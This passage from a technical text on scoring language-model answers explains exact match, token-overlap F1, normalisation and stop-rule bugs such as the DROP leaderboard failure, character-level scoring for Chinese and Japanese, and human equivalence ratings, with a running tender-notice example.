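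Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) shows how much a better comparison can change scores. The Open LLM Leaderboard was a public ranking of open models, and one of its tests had 1,324 hard mathematics problems. Models had to end with a fixed sentence containing the answer, which a program converted to a symbolic expression and compared with the reference. The program rejected 0.333333 where the reference was 1/3, and "k = 1" where the reference was 1. It also failed to find many answers, for instance when a model put the result in a box instead of using the fixed sentence.

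After Hugging Face replaced its scoring program and rescored all 3,751 models, the average model was credited with 61 more correct answers, a gain of 4.66 points. The scores of DeepSeek models, which usually box their answers, almost tripled. These gains combine the effects of fixes to finding, converting and comparing answers, so they don't show how much tolerance alone raised scores.

### The DROP failure

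About fourteen months earlier, the same leaderboard had removed a whole benchmark because of details like these. *DROP* (2019) asks questions about paragraphs of text, and answering them requires counting, sorting or arithmetic. Two-thirds of the answers in its training set are numbers. Its scoring reuses SQuAD's exact match and adds a version of token-overlap F1 that drops to 0 when the numbers in the two answers don't agree. A mistake in handling numbers therefore affects most of the dataset.

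In 2023 Hugging Face's *Open LLM Leaderboard* added DROP, and the great majority of models scored below 10 out of 100 on F1. For most of them, the DROP score was unrelated to their average on the other tests, though better models should have scored higher.

The first cause was in the normalisation. In one example the reference was 10, and the model wrote 10, two line breaks and then "Passage: The 2011 census recorded a population of 1,001,360". The scoring code went through these steps:

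1. It split the text at spaces, hyphens and vertical bars. A line break was not on this list, so "10", the line breaks and "Passage:" stayed together as one piece.
2. It removed the colon.
3. It converted every piece that was a number to a standard form. The reference "10" became "10.0". The piece with "Passage" in it was not a number, so its "10" stayed as it was.
4. It cleaned up the remaining spaces and line breaks, which finally separated "10" from "passage".

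The code then looked for "10.0" among the model's words, found only "10", and scored the correct answer 0. Fixing this step alone would have raised F1 only to 0.25, because just one of the output's seven different words after normalisation would match, giving a precision of 1/7 and a recall of 1. The larger question was why the model had gone on writing about a census.

Hugging Face and the team behind Zeno, a tool for inspecting model outputs, examined the results of five models. None of the five answered any question correctly when the reference was a decimal number, and good models that wrote long answers scored lower than weaker ones. Both patterns arose because the evaluation software stopped each model at the first full stop it produced. A model that was about to write 12.25 was cut off at 12. A model that answered with a whole number produced no full stop, so it kept generating text.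 Models that were better at imitating the solved examples in the prompt more readily went on to invent the next passage, stopping only at the end of its first sentence.

To test this explanation, the team cut the stored answers at the first line break instead and rescored them. The new scores agreed well with the models' results on other tests, but this method could not restore the missing decimals. In 10% of cases, the reference was a decimal number and the model had started it correctly before the software cut it off. Including other answers that may have been cut off, more than half of the examples would have needed a new run. A full update of the leaderboard had taken eight years of GPU time, much of it for DROP.

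The software closely followed the official DROP code, so the problem wasn't a copying error. Hugging Face removed DROP from the leaderboard until someone wrote a new version of the scoring. A similar failure could occur in extraction if a badly chosen stop rule cuts off a decimal amount, and the score alone would make it look as if the model can't read prices.

In a discussion on the leaderboard's page, a user who tried to reproduce the DROP results reported an F1 of 0.206 when the software processed two prompts at a time and 0.1464 when it processed eight. Hugging Face confirmed that this batch size changes the scores of generated answers, and said that the leaderboard always used a batch size of 1.

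### Different tests with the same name

So far exact match has meant that two whole strings are equal, but other evaluations use the name for looser tests. For English and Bengali, Bhowmik and colleagues used a prefix test, which checks only whether the response begins with the reference answer. It accepts a response with an explanation after the answer but not before it. In its plain form, it also accepts "14" when the reference is "1".

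The penalty for reasoning first also differs between the two languages. DeepSeek-R1 70B scored 17.9 points higher in Bengali than in English by exact match, but 5.7 points higher in English by its judged score.

Sainju, Jarosz and colleagues (2026), in *A corrective agentic hybrid RAG and an operations-grounded evaluation*, use a containment test. Their system answers staff questions from the records of the Advanced Photon Source, an X-ray facility near Chicago. Its answers are whole paragraphs, which would almost never exactly match a short reference, so an answer scores 1 if it contains the normalised reference or one of its aliases. The system reached 32.7% on this test, while a language model acting as judge accepted 69.4% of the answers. Part of the difference comes from paraphrases and units, such as "nanocoulombs" for "nC". Sainju and colleagues warn against reading the lower figure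 as the system's accuracy.

Containment can mark a wrong answer as correct. For example, the wrong answer "14 March 2026" contains the reference "4 March 2026". *A Negative Result on Cross-Model Activation Transfer in a Pythia Multi-Hop Setting* (2026) avoids this by requiring the reference to appear as complete words, and reports equality, this word-based containment and plain containment as three separate scores. Word boundaries don't help when the answer negates the reference, as in "not 4 March 2026 but 14 May 2026".

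The choice of test changes the result for the five tender outputs considerably:

| Test | Text compared | Outputs that pass | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equality | value from a strict parser | A | 1 of 5 |
| Equality | value after repairing the comma | A, E | 2 of 5 |
| Equality as dates | value after repairing the comma | A, C, E | 3 of 5 |
| Prefix | whole output | none | 0 of 5 |
| Containment | whole output | A, D, E | 3 of 5 |

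Two of these tests accept three of the five outputs, but not the same three. The date comparison rejects D, which a program can't use, while containment rejects C, which a program can use. Stanford CRFM's *HELM Lite* (2023) marks down correct answers in the wrong format because a program may have to read them.

### What a report has to state

The name of a benchmark doesn't settle these choices either. For MMLU, a widely used set of multiple-choice questions, Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* found three different implementations in use. To reproduce an exact match score, a reader needs to know:

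- the scoring code and its version, the prompt, the stop rule, the length limit and the batch size;
- how the parser found the answer, and whether the model got another try if it failed;
- whether the test was equality, prefix or containment;
- the normalisation steps in order, and the language they were written for;
- the type of each field and any numeric tolerance;
- the number of references and outputs per question, and whether the score is the best or the average;
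- how failed outputs and blank fields counted.

The number of questions belongs there too. *Profile-Then-Reason* used 50 questions per setting, and warns that differences below about 0.10 may then be chance.

Fan and colleagues cover most of this list in half a page. Their script takes the text after the last "Answer:" marker. If there is no marker, it asks the model again with more randomness each time, up to three attempts in all. It then applies the four SQuAD steps and tests for equality. An answer from the third attempt therefore gets the same credit as one from the first. The script also deletes only ASCII punctuation, so a Chinese answer ending in a Chinese full stop fails against a reference without one.

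For the tender example, one sentence is enough to report the score and how it was computed: "The closing_date string from a strict parser equalled the reference for 1 of 5 questions after the four SQuAD normalisation steps, with one output and one reference per question and unparseable outputs counted as 0."

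## Token-overlap F1

Exact match treats a near miss like a wild guess. For SQuAD, Rajpurkar and colleagues also reported token-overlap F1, which a script computes in five steps:

1. Normalise the generated answer and the reference with the same four steps as for exact match.
2. Split both strings at the spaces into tokens, which here are always whole words or numbers.
3. Count the shared tokens. For each distinct token, take the smaller of its two counts, then add these up.
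4. Compute precision, recall and F1.
5. If there are several references, repeat this for each and keep the highest F1.

With m tokens in the answer, n in the reference and c shared:

Precision = c / m

Recall = c / n

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2c / (m + n)

If the answer and the reference share no tokens, the harmonic mean is 0/0, so *BOS Summary* (Zhu, Zare Zade and colleagues, 2026) sets F1 to 0. Using the smaller count in step 3 stops an answer from gaining by repeating a token. For example, "Leeds Leeds Leeds" against "Leeds" has one shared token, not three, and scores 2/(3 + 1) = 0.5.

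The score for a dataset is the average over its questions. Fan and colleagues again average over the references in step 5.

### The five tender outputs

The reference "14 March 2026" has three tokens after normalisation. A JSON parser can't extract a value from D, so the table gives the score for its whole sentence as raw text. E's score applies only if the parser repairs the comma.

| Output | After normalisation | Answer tokens | Shared | Precision | Recall | F1 |
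|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | `14 march 2026` | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | `14 may 2026` | 3 | 2 | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| C | `20260314` | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | `closing date is 14 march 2026` | 6 | 3 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.667 |
| E | `14 march 2026` | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The average is 0.667. B has the wrong month but scores the same as D, which has the right date. C also has the right date but scores 0. With a strict parser, D and E both score 0 and the average falls to 0.333.

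Token-overlap F1 also depends on which text the script scores. If the script skips the parser and compares whole outputs with the reference, removing punctuation turns A into "closingdate 14 march 2026". The field name counts as an extra word, so the perfect answer scores 6/7, or 0.857.

Partial credit makes little sense for a date. "14 May 2026" gets two-thirds credit despite being the wrong date, and any other date in 2026 written in this style scores at least 0.333 because it shares the year. *DROP* sets F1 to 0 when the numbers disagree, but this doesn't help with B, because both dates contain 14 and 2026 and the month is a word.

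### Extra words

Suppose an answer of m tokens contains all n tokens of the reference. Then c = n, so recall is 1 and

F1 = 2n / (n + m)

If the answer has k extra words, m = n + k and the score is 2n / (2n + k). The cost of each extra word depends on the length of the reference:

| Reference length | 1 extra word | 3 extra words | 10 extra words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 token | 0.667 | 0.400 | 0.167 |
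| 3 tokens | 0.857 | 0.667 | 0.375 |
| 10 tokens | 0.952 | 0.870 | 0.667 |

Swapping the answer and the reference exchanges precision and recall but leaves F1 the same, so missing words lower the score as much as extra ones. "Monsoon trough" and "movement of the monsoon trough" score 0.667 whichever one is the reference. This suits phrases whose boundaries people can reasonably choose differently. On the SQuAD development set, human answers reached an F1 of 93.9 for dates but only 82.4 for verb phrases, where people have more choice about which words to include.

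Token-overlap F1 is less suitable for models that give wordy answers. Chen, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Cross-Scenario Generality of Agentic Memory Systems*, measured how the answering prompt affects F1 on LoCoMo, a set of questions about long, multi-session conversations. They gave GPT-4o-mini, an older OpenAI model, the conversation itself and changed only the instructions for answering. The average F1 was 18.7 out of 100 with the prompt from one earlier paper, 36.1 with the prompt from the LoCoMo paper, and 52.9 with a prompt for terse answers.

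Chen and colleagues attribute the whole 34-point difference to wordiness. They don't report judged correctness for the three prompts, so some of the difference could come from better or worse answers. But wordiness alone could produce a gap this large, since a correct nine-word answer that contains the one-word reference scores only 0.2. The ten methods in their main comparison were only within 21.5 points of each other on LoCoMo when a language model judged the answers. Differences in F1 between two papers therefore mean little if the papers used different answering prompts.

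In one example, the reference answer is "Sweden". The answer "Sweden" scores 1.00, and "The country is Sweden" scores 2/(1 + 4), or 0.40, if "the" counts as a token. The SQuAD normalisation steps remove the article, and this small change alone raises the score to 2/(1 + 3), or 0.50.

Structured extraction avoids much of this problem because a JSON field usually holds only the value. The problem remains when a fallback scores the raw text, as it did for D, or when a model writes "approximately 250,000 euros, excluding VAT" in a field where the annotator wrote "250,000 euros".

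### One wrong word

Now suppose that an answer has the same n tokens as the reference, except that a wrong one replaces one of them. Then m = n and c = n − 1, so

F1 = 2(n − 1) / 2n = (n − 1) / n

B is the case n = 3. One wrong word lowers the score less in a longer text, and in a 20-word clause it leaves a score of 0.95. The formula ignores which word is wrong, so an error in a digit or a "not" lowers the score exactly as much as an error in a preposition.

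In this example, the reference is an invented rule from a tender notice, "Bidders may not submit more than three tenders per lot", which has ten tokens.

| Answer | Correct? | Answer tokens | Shared | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bidders may submit more than three tenders per lot | no | 9 | 9 | 0.947 |
| Bidders may not submit more than five tenders per lot | no | 10 | 9 | 0.900 |
| Each bidder can hand in up to three tenders for every lot | yes | 12 | 3 | 0.273 |

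The first answer states the opposite of the rule and scores highest. The third is correct but shares only "three", "tenders" and "lot" with the reference, and "bidder" doesn't match "bidders". Because the script keeps the best score across references, adding more would raise the third answer's score but never lower the scores of the first two.

An answer can also negate the annotation by adding a word. "Not 14 March 2026" scores 0.857 against "14 March 2026", which is higher than the score of the correct sentence D.

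### Exact match and F1 on the same item

If exact match and F1 use the same normalisation and references, exact match is never higher than F1 on any item. When exact match is 1, the normalised answer is identical to some reference and so has the same tokens, which makes the best F1 over all references 1 as well. When exact match is 0, F1 can't be lower. Average exact match over a dataset is therefore never higher than average F1.

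An answer can have an F1 of 1 without being an exact match, because F1 ignores word order. "March 14, 2026" fails exact match against "14 March 2026" but has an F1 of 1, which is the fairer score because the dates are the same. However, "14 lots at 3 sites" also has an F1 of 1 against "3 lots at 14 sites", which means something different.

The inequality makes it possible to work out how close the failed answers came. If EM and F1 are the two averages as fractions, the items that fail exact match have an average F1 of

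(F1 − EM) / (1 − EM)

Human answers to the SQuAD test questions scored 77.0% on exact match and 86.8% on F1, so the 23% that failed exact match had an average F1 of 0.43. The statistical model that Rajpurkar and colleagues built as a baseline scored 40.4% on exact match and 51.0% on F1, so its answers that failed exact match had an average F1 of 0.18. When people missed the exact wording, their answers still overlapped with the reference much more than the model's did.

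### Empty strings and unanswerable questions

Token-overlap F1 is at least as high as exact match unless the answer and the reference are both empty. In that case the strings are identical, so exact match is 1, but they share no tokens, so F1 is 0 under the rule that no overlap scores 0. An evaluator who scores optional fields has to add a rule that two empty strings score 1 and that an empty string scores 0 against anything else. Otherwise, a model loses F1 credit each time it correctly leaves a field blank.

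Normalisation can also turn an answer into an empty string. In a school record, the SQuAD steps delete the grade "A" because it matches an English article. They also delete "A+" and "A-", because removing the punctuation leaves only the article. A missing grade therefore counts as an exact match for any of the three, and a correct "A" gets an F1 of 0 unless the script has the extra rule.

Some questions have no answer in the text, and annotators may disagree about which ones. For 2.6% of SQuAD's development and test questions, at least one of the additional crowdworkers marked the question unanswerable. If "no answer" counted as a reference like any other, the best-reference rule would give a model full credit for abstaining on any question that even one annotator had marked unanswerable.

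Zhu and colleagues describe how QuAC, a set of questions asked in conversations about a text, handles references that disagree about whether a question can be answered. If at least half of the references say that it can't, the model must abstain to get any credit. If fewer than half do, the script removes those references and scores the answer against the rest. With five references, it takes three abstentions to make the question count as unanswerable.

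### Languages without spaces

Splitting at spaces works for English but not for Chinese or Japanese, which don't put spaces between words. A whole answer becomes a single token, so F1 can only be 0 or 1, like exact match. Fan and colleagues therefore remove all spaces from Chinese answers and count shared characters instead of words. This also avoids having to choose a program to split Chinese text into words, since different programs split it differently.

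Character-level F1 scores are not comparable with word-level ones. If the annotation is the Japanese date 2026年3月14日 (14 March 2026) and the answer gives the wrong month, 2026年5月14日, nine of the ten characters match and F1 is 0.9. The same error scores 0.667 when the dates are written in English, and 0 if the scoring script treats the Japanese date as one token. Unrelated names can also overlap. 東京都 (Tokyo Metropolis) and 京都市 (Kyoto City) share two of their three characters and score 0.667.

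How answers are split into tokens matters for the results in *On the Tip of the Tongue* (Sok, Yeom and colleagues, 2026), which asked 16 open models the same kind of factual questions in seven languages. It split Chinese and Japanese answers into characters and Korean answers into words. Averaged over the models, exact match was almost the same in Japanese (3.7%) and Korean (3.5%), but F1 was 25.1 in Japanese and 5.4 in Korean.

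The difference also affects conclusions about improvement. The experiment tested whether models answer better when given the first token of the correct answer. This raised exact match more in Korean (+8.1 points) than in Japanese (+5.8), but raised F1 more in Japanese (+25.7) than in Korean (+14.4). Sok and colleagues warn that their Chinese and Japanese F1 scores aren't comparable with those of the other languages. A multilingual extraction benchmark that averages F1 over languages has the same problem.

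### Turning F1 into a yes or no

When evaluators need a yes-or-no judgment, they usually accept an answer if its F1 reaches a threshold. Yu, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward*, used this method to decide whether two answers from the same model are equivalent. They drew 16 answers to each question and used the agreement among them to measure the model's confidence. Comparing every pair with a language model as judge takes 120 calls per question, so they tried F1 instead.

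They set the threshold once per model family, choosing the value that gave the best agreement with the judge on training answers. This was 0.50 for Llama and Mistral and 0.80 for Qwen, so a threshold that works for one family's answers may not work for another's.

Replacing the judge with F1 worked well on short answers. Yu and colleagues used AUROC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, to measure how well the resulting confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. On HotpotQA, whose answers are mostly short names, the F1 version's AUROC was within 0.019 of the judge version's for every model family. On MS MARCO, where answers are full sentences, it was 0.149 lower for Qwen and 0.131 lower for Mistral. Yu and colleagues think F1 split equivalent sentences into separate groups because paraphrases share few words.

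With an F1 threshold of t, an answer with one wrong word passes if (n − 1)/n is at least t, so the reference must have at least 1/(1 − t) words. An answer with k extra words passes if k is at most 2n(1 − t)/t.

| Threshold | One wrong word passes if the reference has | Extra words allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 2 or more words | up to 2n |
| 0.80 | 5 or more words | up to n/2 |

In the tender example, a threshold of 0.50 accepts A, B, D and E, and a threshold of 0.80 accepts only A and E. B and D both score 0.667, so no threshold accepts D and rejects B. C scores 0, so no threshold above 0 accepts it.

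With a threshold, two answers can also be equivalent to a third but not to each other. At 0.50, "14 May 2026" is equivalent to both "14 March 2026" and "14 May 2027", but those two score only 0.333 against each other. Yu and colleagues go through the answers in order and compare each one with the first member of every existing group, so the groups can depend on the order of the answers.

### F1 over rows, entities and spans

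F1 can also count units other than fields and words. Schubert and Bießmann (2026), in *Evaluating Structured Information Extraction with Open Models*, count table rows. They had open models extract courses from 100 academic transcripts submitted by applicants to a German master's programme. Each of the 952 reference rows holds a field of study, a course name, a grade and the credits awarded. The script joins these four cells into one unit, so a row counts as a match only if all four agree after light normalisation. The normalisation doesn't remove articles, so a grade of "A" is kept.

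One transcript lists a course in operating systems with 3.0 credits for theory and 1.0 for practical work, and the annotation rules say to take the first figure. A model that returned 1.0 would have five of the row's six words and numbers right, for a token-overlap F1 of 0.833. Row F1 counts the same answer as one false positive and one false negative, so the row adds nothing to the score. A model could get three of the four columns right in every row and still have a row F1 of 0. The best of the 35 configurations reached a row F1 of 0.509, which measures how well complete rows matched and gives very little information about the share of correct words. The script also counts output in the wrong structure as an empty table, so the score depends on both content and format.

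Another common unit is the named entity, a stretch of text marked as a person, an organisation, a date or some other type. Under strict matching, an entity counts only if its first word, last word and type all agree with the reference. Partial matching accepts an overlap, for full or half credit. In the tender sentence, suppose the reference marks "City of Leeds" as an organisation and "14 March 2026" as a date. A system gets the date right but marks only "Leeds" as the organisation:

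| Rule | True positives | False positives | False negatives | Entity F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Half credit for an overlap | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Full credit for an overlap | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |

If partial matches receive full credit, a system that marked the entire sentence as one organisation would still match "City of Leeds". Strict matching penalises a boundary error as much as a wrong organisation.

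Token overlap can also score spans, which are passages marked in a text. For *Can LLMs extract human-like fine-grained evidence for evidence-based fact-checking?*, Jarolím, Fajčík and Makaiová (2025) had two people highlight the passages that support a claim in each of 186 Czech or Slovak examples. Because the two could mark different numbers of passages, their script computed F1 for every possible pair and used the Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for optimal pairing, to find the one-to-one pairing with the highest total F1. The score for an example is the average F1 of the pairs.

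Suppose one person marks "14 March 2026" and "City of Leeds" and the other marks only "14 March". The two dates form a pair with an F1 of 0.8. "City of Leeds" has no partner, so it doesn't lower the average. Jarolím and colleagues chose this rule because nobody had asked the annotators to mark every relevant passage. Their two annotators' average score was 48 out of 100. When a task does require completeness, as extraction usually does, the rule would hide missing values.

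Before scoring, they also removed stop words, which are common words that carry little meaning on their own. Their list includes the Czech words for "no", "is not" and "without". Removing these does little harm when both sides highlight passages in the same text, since neither can change the wording. When a model writes the values itself, removing them would make a statement and its negation equal.

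"F1" can refer to different metrics within one table. For multiple-choice questions, Zhu and colleagues use macro-F1, which treats each option as a class, computes an F1 for each class from its right and wrong predictions, and averages these scores. For QuAC, they report token-overlap F1 and exact match, but their results table puts token-overlap F1 under "Acc." and exact match under "F1". Llama-3.1-8B answering directly scores 51.60 and 17.30 in these columns, which confirms this reading because exact match can't exceed token-overlap F1. Its average F1 of 42.86 in the last column therefore combines three macro-F1 scores with one exact match score.

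## Human annotations as reference and as judge

Exact match and token-overlap F1 both depend on the choices of the person who wrote the reference. People can also judge the generated answers directly, which shows how many correct answers the scoring script rejected.

### Choices the guidelines have to settle

Two careful annotators can fill in the same record differently. The table shows some choices they would face with the tender notice from Leeds and a few invented variants of it.

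| Choice | Text | Possible references |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary | issued by the City of Leeds | "City of Leeds", "Leeds" |
| Notation | closes on 14 March 2026 | "14 March 2026", "2026-03-14" |
| Missing detail | closes in March 2026 | "March 2026", "2026-03-01", null |
| Calculation | opens on 1 March 2026 for 13 days | "2026-03-14", null |
| Absence | no closing date given | null, an empty string, "unknown" |

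Any of these references is defensible. If the guidelines don't choose, the annotators will, and not always in the same way.

Answer boundaries are hard to settle with one general rule. Rajpurkar and colleagues asked their additional crowdworkers for the shortest span that answered the question, but the workers still often marked different spans. Singh and colleagues describe two model outputs that each left out a word. One gave an ISBN, the number that identifies a book, without the prefix "ISBN:", which they call a harmless difference. The other gave "ISITEK" instead of "ISITEK Project", which they call a real error. Both outputs get the same scores despite this difference, since both fail exact match and have a token-overlap F1 of 0.667. A rule excluding labels from values would have prevented the first mismatch.

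Category names also need rules. In *Privacy-preserving augmentation of structured telehealth activity data in diabetes patients*, Wiesmüller, Kreiner and colleagues (2026) extracted physical activities from German notes by patients in Austria. They sorted the activities into 34 types, so that mountain biking and using an exercise bike both counted as cycling. Their language model sometimes returned the English name of an activity, and they checked its answers by hand before scoring them.

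For dates, the guidelines have to say whether a calculated value counts. Goh and Mueller (2026) wrote a set of insurance claims for *Real-Time Trustworthiness Scoring for LLM Structured Outputs and Data Extraction*, with instructions to give dates in ISO notation and to return null rather than make assumptions. In one claim, submitted on 16 August 2025, a customer describes an accident that happened "yesterday". The reference gives the accident date as 15 August, so a simple calculation does not count as an assumption here. In their financial news data, by contrast, the instructions allow only entities that the text explicitly mentions. A model that applies one dataset's rule to the other loses points for a reasonable answer.

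### Human scores as a yardstick

To estimate human performance on SQuAD, Rajpurkar and colleagues treated the second answer to each question as a system's answer and scored it against the other answers. This gave 77.0% exact match and 86.8% F1 on the test questions, and 80.3% and 90.5% on the development questions.

Systems can score higher than the crowdworkers. In *Tomayto, Tomahto. Beyond Token-level Answer Equivalence for Question Answering Evaluation*, Bulian, Buck and colleagues (2022) tested Luke, a model from 2020, and it reached 89.8% exact match and 95.0% F1 on the development questions. The comparison favours the system in several ways. The crowdworkers answered at a recommended speed of five questions in two minutes. From tens of thousands of training examples, the system learned where SQuAD's annotators tend to start and end an answer. Each human answer was also compared with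 at least one fewer reference, because it could not serve as its own reference.

Agreement between people would not limit a system's score even in a fair comparison. Suppose three annotators fill in a yes/no field, and each is right 80% of the time, independently of the others. Two of them agree when both are right or both are wrong:

0.8² + 0.2² = 68%

If the majority answer becomes the reference, it is right when all three or exactly two of them are right:

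0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 89.6%

A system that is always right therefore scores 89.6% against this reference, far above the 68% agreement between two people.

In one task studied by Wiesmüller and colleagues, a program had to decide whether a patient's note added to or corrected the activities the patient had already logged. Three specialists annotated 1,000 notes, and another expert settled the disputed ones. The specialists' agreement with each other, expressed as an F1 score, was only 0.52, while a rule-based program reached 0.73 against the final reference. Wiesmüller and colleagues think the program did better because they had designed it to handle only the obvious cases.

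The low agreement reflects ambiguity in the notes, many of which didn't make clear whether the activity was new or already in the log. When the specialists agreed that an entry needed changing, they made the same change in 89 of 102 cases. Clearer rules on what counts as a new activity would therefore help more than clearer rules on how to record it.

### When the reference is wrong

A model loses points for a correct answer when the reference annotation is wrong. In *Leveraging large language models to populate structured clinical case report forms*, Nachbar, Yi and colleagues (2026) used Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, to fill in research forms from German notes about prostate cancer patients. Hospital staff had already filled in the 61 fields for each patient as part of their routine work. For the ten test patients, a medical physicist checked the staff's entries and changed about 7.5%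 of the values. The changes affected 31 fields, most often the date of diagnosis and the date of the first ECOG score, which rates how well a patient copes with daily life.

Without these corrections, a model that made no mistakes would have scored about 92.5%. The errors were also about as common as the model's own, since it gave a different value from the corrected reference in 8.6% of cases. For the 90 patients used to develop the instructions, the team only spot-checked the staff's entries. Nachbar and colleagues sorted the results for both groups into six cases:

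| Reference | Model | 90 patients, spot-checked | 10 patients, fully checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| a value | the same value | 75.2% | 79.0% |
| "unknown" | "unknown" | 8.4% | 4.8% |
| "unknown" | a value | 2.1% | 3.0% |
| blank | a value | 4.7% | 2.5% |
| a value | "unknown" | 1.5% | 2.0% |
| a value | a different value | 8.1% | 8.6% |

The first two rows count as matches, which gives 83.6% for the first group and 83.8% for the second. The rows where only the model has a value are harder to interpret. In the fully checked group, they were mostly real errors, because the model confused two ways of staging a tumour. In the spot-checked group, many were gaps in the reference. For 24 patients, the staff had left the date of the first ECOG score blank and the model had supplied one. Exact match counted all 24 as errors, although the notes contained a date in 23 of these cases and the model had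 the right one in 14.

Some of the remaining mismatches come from conventions. Nine of the ten diagnosis dates in the test set fall on the first day of a month, presumably because the notes gave only the month and the staff had to enter a full date. Unknown dates also needed a value, and the model used 1 January 1901, which a reader who didn't know the convention would take for a mistake.

Singh and colleagues found a 3% error rate in five random samples of 100 text records each, so chance alone could move the estimate by about 1.5 points in either direction. They corrected the errors they found, but any errors outside the samples remain. The text references may also favor Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of the 21 models tested, because it drafted them before a person accepted or edited them. It came fourth overall, so any advantage from sharing the references' wording was not enough to put it first.

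In *LLM Structured Output Benchmarks are Riddled with Mistakes*, Goh and Mueller (2025) write that every public extraction benchmark they examined was full of wrong and inconsistent references. Both work for Cleanlab, which sells software for detecting such errors, and they used that software for the audit. They give no error rate, so their finding can't be compared with the 7.5% or the 3%.

Goh and Mueller's examples are specific enough for a reader to check. In a set of financial texts, "assets" is labeled as a financial entity in one sentence but not in a very similar one, and Louisiana is labeled as a political entity while Texas is labeled as a location. In a set of personal data, the date of an examination is labeled as a date of birth. Other examples are less clear. In one message, the recipient is asked to "complete the process" on a secured portal with a 16-digit number, which is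 labeled as a credit card number. Goh and Mueller think it is probably a reference code, but the text fits either reading.

They repaired the financial data mainly by changing the schema. They removed five ambiguous fields, including the one for financial entities, and merged the two fields for places. If annotators can't apply a field consistently, a model can't be expected to either, and dropping the field may be better than correcting its values one by one.

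### Asking people whether an answer is acceptable

Even a correct reference is only one way of writing the answer. Bulian and colleagues, a team at Google Research, asked people whether answers that had failed exact match on SQuAD were acceptable anyway. Their definition of equivalence has a direction. An answer can replace the reference if it meets two conditions, given the question and the source text:

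- It contains at least the relevant information that the reference contains.
- It adds nothing misleading and no excessive superfluous information.

An answer may be more informative than the reference but not less. For the question of why Warsaw has so many plant species, the reference was just "location". One system answered with a longer phrase about the city's position in the border region of several floral regions. Raters could accept this answer, but they should reject "location" if the longer phrase were the reference. Token-overlap F1 is 0.14 whichever phrase is the reference.

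Each rater saw the question, the source text, the reference and the system's answer, then went through up to four yes/no questions:

1. Is the second answer completely different from the first?
2. Would it tell the person asking at least as much, without leaving out anything important or adding anything misleading or superfluous?
3. Does it remove important information?
4. Does it add misleading or excessive superfluous information?

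The rating ended once a rater answered "yes" to question 1 or question 2. An answer counted as equivalent if the rater said "no" to question 1 and "yes" to question 2. An earlier version asked only whether the second answer could replace the first, which confused many raters, so the team spelled out the conditions in the question.

In the tender example, A and the repaired E match the reference exactly and would not reach the raters. The table applies the four questions to the other three outputs and to two new answers:

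| Answer | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Question 4 | Equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B: 14 May 2026 | yes | | | | no |
| C: 2026-03-14 | no | yes | | | yes |
| D: The closing date is 14 March 2026. | no | yes | | | yes |
| March 2026 | no | no | yes | no | no |
| 14 March 2026 at noon | no | no | no | yes | no |

The last answer fails because the notice gives no time of day. The results for B, C and D match the person's verdicts in the original example. D passes because none of the questions is about format.

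### Agreement among the raters

Bulian and colleagues collected 23,260 ratings of 17,655 pairs, each made up of a system's answer and a reference. Some pairs had several ratings, and any two ratings of the same pair agreed 92% of the time. To correct for agreement by chance, the team calculated Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

The observed disagreement was 8%. Raters accepted roughly half the pairs, so two people answering at random in these proportions would disagree about half the time. This gives an alpha of 1 − 0.08/0.5 = 0.84, the value the team reports. By convention, researchers look for an alpha above 0.8.

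### How many failed answers were acceptable

Overall, the raters judged 55% of the pairs equivalent, although every one of them had failed exact match. The share was 69.9% for SQuAD's training questions and about 45% for the development questions. Bulian and colleagues then split the development pairs again and measured how often each automatic score agreed with the raters on the larger part, their test split:

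| Score | Agreement with the raters |
|---|---|
| Exact match | 54.7% |
| Token-overlap F1 of at least 0.5 | 76.0% |
| Token-overlap F1 with a tuned threshold | 82.9% |
| Trained classifier | 89.7% |

Exact match agrees with the raters only on the pairs they rejected, because all the pairs had failed exact match. Its agreement would be much higher on a full set of answers, most of which match exactly.

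The team trained the classifier, a small language model called BERT, on 9,090 of the rated pairs. Its input is the answer, the reference and the question. The question matters because "secondary school" can replace "secondary school teachers" if the question already asks about teachers. Adding the source text made the classifier slightly worse, perhaps because only 2% to 3% of the pairs required a close reading of that text.

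The ratings also show how far the automatic scores were from the true performance of three systems on the whole development set. The last column, calculated from the others, is the share of exact-match failures that raters accepted.

| System | Exact match | Token-overlap F1 | Accepted by raters | Failures accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiDAF | 71.6% | 80.8 | 83.3% | 41% |
| XLNet | 88.6% | 94.2 | 96.7% | 71% |
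| Luke | 89.8% | 95.0 | 96.8% | 68% |

For the two stronger systems, Luke and XLNet, about 70% of the answers that failed exact match were acceptable. Exact match also exaggerated the difference between them, putting Luke 1.2 points ahead when the raters found a difference of only 0.1 points, well within the margin of error.

Average F1 was only about two points below the raters' figure, partly because errors in individual scores cancel out. For a question about how far sea levels would rise, the answer "0.5–1.4 m" scores 0 against the reference "50–140 cm", although the two are the same. "P is not equal to NP" scores 0.84 against "NP is not equal to co-NP", a different statement in complexity theory. Bulian and colleagues also found that the share of acceptable answers was similar at all levels of F1 above 0, so an answer with an F1 of 0.6 was about as likely to be acceptable as one with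 0.3.

### One reference or several

SQuAD's development questions have up to six references each, and three on average. Bulian and colleagues calculated F1 again with only one reference per question:

| System | One reference | All references | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiDAF | 73.3 | 80.8 | 7.5 |
| XLNet | 86.6 | 94.2 | 7.5 |
| Luke | 87.3 | 95.0 | 7.7 |

F1 was about ten points below the raters' figure with a single reference, compared with two points below with multiple references. The trained classifier gained only about four points from the extra references because it could already recognise many rewordings.

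Most extraction datasets have one reference per field, so fields that hold names or phrases could have a gap closer to ten points than two. A date or an amount in a fixed notation usually has only one correct string, so more references would add little. An evaluator with a limited budget could therefore collect extra references only for the free-text fields.

### Generated answers

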